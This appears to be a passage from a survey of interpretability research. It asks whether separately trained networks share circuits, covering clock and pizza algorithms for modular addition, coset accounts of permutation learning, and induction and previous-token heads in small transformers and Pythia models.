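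To see how much the choice of families varies, Chughtai and colleagues trained networks from 50 seeds on shuffles of five objects. Most networks used two families, typically sign and standard, but some used more, and none used the largest. The sign family consistently appeared first. Networks did not always use the simplest or most efficient family. They used the standard family more often than another of the same size that performs better for the same total size of weights. Transformers used fewer families than MLPs, although they had more parameters. These results support the view that the networks share an algorithm but not the parts that carry it out. Schiffman's cores for modular addition, which used different rotations in different seeds, also fit this description.

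### The coset account

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe how other researchers came to doubt that even the algorithm was shared. In 2024, Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and concluded that the networks used cosets instead of multiplying matrices.

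A coset is a set of operations that share a specific property, such as the 24 shuffles that move object 1 to place 4. If the first shuffle moves object 1 to place 3, and the second moves whatever is in place 3 to place 4, the combined shuffle must be one of those 24. Four such facts, each about a different object, are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

The two accounts are hard to separate because they involve the same quantities. In the 5 × 5 matrices, the entry in row 4 and column 1 is 1 for exactly those 24 shuffles and 0 for the rest. A network that tracks this coset will therefore have activations in the directions that the matrix method predicts, and removing those directions would ruin the performance of either kind of network. Explained variance and this kind of ablation cannot distinguish the accounts, so a researcher has to look at how individual neurons combine the two inputs.

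### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in clock addition. They compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed to weight the two numbers equally. The second network cannot use attention to multiply the cosines and sines. Instead, it computes the answer from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. Zhong and colleagues call this procedure the pizza because it uses the inside of the circle and not just the edge.

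The direction of the midpoint gives the answer once the network doubles its angle. The table shows this for an ordinary clock.

| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Angle of the midpoint | Doubled angle | Distance of the midpoint from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 30°, which is 1 | 0.26 |
| 6 + 7 | 180° and 210° | 195° | 390° = 30°, which is 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 4 | 300° and 120° | none | none | 0 |

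Doubling the angle needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The method fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The pizza algorithm's score for an answer is the clock algorithm's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, the midpoint's distance from the centre, so it becomes less reliable as the numbers approach opposite sides. Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In the network with fixed attention, accuracy fell to 32.8 percent when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, but was 91.4 percent when they kept three.

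They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart:

- The pizza uses only the sum of the two numbers' vectors, so a small change to either vector has the same effect on the output. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in the ordinary one.
- In a pizza, the score of the right answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues compared how much this score varies among sums with the same difference and among all sums. The ratio was 0.17 in the network with fixed attention and 0.85 in the ordinary one.

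For single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the output scores, but the clock formula still explained 75 percent. The clock formula did this well because the pizza formula's extra factor is never negative, so the two mostly agree on which answers should score high. A researcher who tested only the clock formula could have taken 75 percent for a reasonable fit. Something like the pizza formula might also explain why Chughtai and colleagues' predicted terms were not quite enough for clock addition.

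To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained transformers whose attention ranged from fixed to fully learned. Networks with mostly learned attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, and those with mostly fixed attention learned the pizza algorithm. The switch between the two was fairly sharp, and it happened at a higher level of learned attention in wider networks. This shows that a network's design can influence its algorithm. It is weaker evidence about the effect of random seeds, because the amount of attention is part of the design.

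The clear division into clocks and pizzas also covers only some of the networks. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on sums absent from their training data arranged the numbers in circles by the study's strict criterion. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later work, so the study does not show how many algorithms the full set contained.

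### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks use one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem makes it possible to split a modular addition into smaller ones. To find 10 + 3 modulo 12, for example, one can divide the sum by 3 and by 4, which leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases. The numbers below 12 that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 are 1, 4, 7 and 10, and those that do so when divided by 4 are 1, 5 and 9. Only 1 is in both lists, so 10 + 3 equals 1 modulo 12.

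Each of these sets is a coset, but a prime such as 59 has no factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets as sets of numbers that lie close together on one of a network's circles. For example, numbers that differ by 7 are next to each other on the circle with frequency 17, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than 2 × 59. A neuron for this circle that responds most strongly when the answer is 20 will respond almost as strongly when it is 13 or 27. On the circle with frequency 3, however, 13 and 27 are 128 degrees away from 20, so neurons for that circle can rule them out.

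This account predicts how many circles a network needs. Suppose that a network picks m frequencies at random and gives them equal weight. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm if

m > [2·ln p − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, a network needs five frequencies for p = 59 and seven for p = 590. The number should therefore grow with the logarithm of p. McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers and confirmed the trend for prime and composite values of p. The exception was MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned vectors for the input numbers, which use every available frequency (29 for p = 59).

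The claim of a shared algorithm is testable, because a network that memorised every sum or used a single circle would contradict it. The claim leaves out how a network gets from two numbers to their sum on a circle, which is where clocks and pizzas differ. McCracken and colleagues accept that difference and compare clocks and pizzas to two programs that run the same search with different data structures. They also suggest that their account covers Stander and colleagues' networks, since every coset is an approximate coset. However, this remains a conjecture for shuffles of five objects, because their definition relies on equal steps around a circle and these shuffles do not form a single circle.

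### One geometry

Later in 2025, largely the same team went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and argued that the clock does not arise naturally at all. The argument starts from McCracken and colleagues' finding that the total input to a neuron in the first hidden layer is close to

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed angles, or phases, for that neuron. If the two phases are equal, this becomes

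(cos wa + cos wb)·cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)·sin φ

The terms in brackets are the coordinates of the sum of the two vectors, which is twice the midpoint. All the neurons for one frequency then depend only on the midpoint, as in the pizza algorithm, and the activations for all pairs of numbers fill a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons depend on each number's position separately, and the activations form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The input doesn't contain cos(w(a + b)) in either case, whereas the clock algorithm would already have computed it at this stage.

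The researchers tested this on 703 networks with one hidden layer, in four designs: transformers with learned attention, transformers with fixed attention, MLPs that receive the sum of the two numbers' vectors, and MLPs that receive the two vectors side by side. For each sampled neuron, they found the pair of numbers that activated it most. The two numbers should be the same if the phases are equal. They were nearly always about the same in the first three designs, but not in the fourth. The difference between the two kinds of transformer was statistically detectable but very small. A clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues also had discs in the first layer.

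In a second test, the researchers used 100 seeds for each model with one, two or three layers, and counted the loops and enclosed cavities in the activations. A disc has neither, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and one cavity. The first three designs mostly had discs in the first layer, and the fourth had tori. Later layers tended towards circles. The method can miss a small hole, and it had done so in every apparent disc in the output scores that the researchers checked by hand.

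This is good evidence that transformers with learned and fixed attention hold the same information in the first hidden layer, but it doesn't show that they have the same circuit. Zhong and colleagues' two networks still differed greatly in their gradients, so their attention layers may work differently even if the resulting activations have the same shape.

Including the fourth design requires a looser standard. The study counts discs and tori as one class because a linear map can flatten a torus into a disc. But no map can recover the torus from the disc, because the disc puts every pair of opposite numbers at the centre. On an ordinary clock, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 would share a point in the disc but have separate points in the torus. The two designs therefore hold different information about the inputs at this stage, although both eventually arrange the answers in a circle.

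### Three induction circuits in one small transformer

In clock addition, the seed affects which frequencies a network uses. The seed can also affect where in a network a circuit forms. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied this with induction circuits in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. Their networks read four pairs of tokens, then the first token of one of those pairs, and had to predict the second token of that pair.

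An induction circuit needs a previous-token head and a matching head in a later layer. In a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, the circuit can therefore occupy layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. All three versions use the same algorithm and wiring.

Musat and colleagues trained several thousand of these networks, each with random starting strengths for two connections. One connection lets the layer-2 head use the output of layer 1, and the other lets the layer-3 head use the output of layer 2. After training, they tested each circuit with the others removed and called the one with the lowest loss the winner.

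The starting strengths largely determined which circuit won. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when its own connection started strong, but the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed both connections to start strong, although it uses only one of them. Musat and colleagues attribute this to competition between circuits. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 share their first head, so they can develop together, whereas the circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs the same layers for different roles. A strong start for the circuit in layers 2 and 3 may hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which makes it easier for the one in layers 1 and 2 to win. The boundary between the two circuits that share a head was also less sharp than the other boundaries.

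The set-up was very restricted. All other relevant connections started at zero, and after every training step the researchers reset the weights in all but seven directions, the ones needed for the three circuits. The experiment therefore shows how the starting weights can determine which of three known circuits a network learns, but not that an unrestricted network would learn one of them. The scoring method also identifies only one circuit even if two contribute.

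Musat and colleagues found a similar result in a less restricted experiment. They trained two five-layer transformers on a task that requires two lookups in a row, and identified the circuits only after training. Each network had a previous-token head, two matching heads and a connection to the output, but one used layers 1, 3 and 4 and the other used layers 1, 2 and 3. These main parts gave 59 percent accuracy in the first network and 72 percent in the second. Adding three helper connections raised accuracy to 92 percent in the first, and adding one raised it to 84 percent in the second. The helpers differed between the networks, so describing only the main parts would have made the circuits look more alike than they were.

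The training data matters too. If some tokens usually have the same partner, a network can memorise those pairs instead of looking them up. Let r be the share of queries about rare tokens, which the network can't memorise, and v the share of the remaining queries in which the partner is not the usual one. Once the network has memorised the usual pairs, the training signal for the induction circuit falls to about

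r + (1 − r)·v

of its original strength. With r = 0.1 and v = 0.2, that is 28 percent. Two networks of the same design could therefore learn induction at different times, or rely on it to different degrees, because their texts repeat the same pairs more or less often.

### Induction and previous-token heads in language models

Induction heads are the best-known circuit that recurs in language models. Olsson and colleagues described them in models of various sizes in 2022. According to Trott, they tend to appear at similar relative depths, and a 2024 study by Singh and colleagues found that they develop similarly during training. Several kinds of specialised circuit start to form after about 2 to 10 billion tokens of training.

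Some of this agreement follows from the definition, since researchers call something an induction circuit only if it has this wiring. The presence of such a circuit in so many models is more informative. Researchers still disagree about how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

Trott's study of previous-token heads, or 1-back heads, compares more seeds. Trott ran the 36 Pythia models, which have from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training on sentences from ten English stories and calculated how much attention each head gave to the preceding token on average. For a sentence of n tokens, this is

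R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j. A value of 1 means that the head always attends only to the preceding token.

For each model, Trott then tracked the highest value among all its heads through training. A single curve, based only on the number of training steps, explained 95 percent of the variation across all 36 models. The value began to rise between about 500 and 2,000 steps. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for models of the same size with different seeds, and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the value began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

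These correlations are less impressive than they look. Any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly. The early checkpoints are also far apart, at 256, 512 and 1,000 steps, so heads that emerged hundreds of steps apart could seem to emerge together. The higher peaks in larger models may partly come from having more heads to choose from. Pythia-14M has 24 heads and Pythia-410M has 384, so the best head in Pythia-410M would probably score higher even if its typical head were no better. All the models also had the same training data and the same number of training steps, either of which could affect when the heads emerge.

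The position of these heads varied more. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest 1-back heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Across all the models, later layers gave less attention to the preceding token, with some sign of a peak in the middle layers. Trott repeated the analysis with other measures of 1-back attention, such as its ratio to the attention that tokens give to themselves. The timing results held, but the position results changed, so the exact pattern across layers is less reliable.

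Trott calls the measure purely behavioural. Like Bali and colleagues' comparison of attention patterns, it is evidence that separately trained models have attention heads that read from the same place, which is only part of the claim that the models have the same parts.

### One language task in two model families

Researchers have also traced a more complex circuit in several language models, which chooses the right name in sentences about Mary and John. Merullo and colleagues (2024) studied it in GPT-2 models, and Tigges and colleagues (2024) in Pythia models. The circuits were similar within each model family but differed between families, and Sun and Toneva's congruity scores later showed the same pattern. Trott reports that Tigges and colleagues also tracked circuits for several tasks during training and found that the circuits developed similarly in Pythia models of different sizes.

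These studies started from a circuit that researchers had already described in GPT-2 small. Searching another model for the same kinds of heads can miss a mechanism made of different parts. However, the difference between the families shows that the search does not find the same circuit everywhere, which makes the agreement within each family more credible.

The task itself explains some of the agreement. A model that solves it by comparing names has to detect which name occurs twice and then favor the other one, so any two circuits that work this way will look alike in outline. A model could instead lower a name's score each time the name appears, as the three-edge circuit that Chen and colleagues found probably does. Agreement on the outline is therefore weak evidence of a shared circuit, and agreement on the types of heads and their connections is stronger evidence.

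Models within a family share their training text and most of their design, but differ in size and starting weights. Their agreement suggests that changing the size and starting weights need not change the circuit. The difference between the GPT-2 and Pythia families could come from the text, the design or both, as with the congruity scores, so it does not show that seeds matter.

To separate these causes, researchers could train both designs on both sets of text, with several seeds for each of the four combinations. The likely cause would be the data if the circuits differed mainly between texts, or the architecture if they differed mainly between designs. Differences between seeds within a combination would show how much depends on the starting weights alone. The Pythia models that Trott used already allow this comparison between seeds for one design and one set of text.
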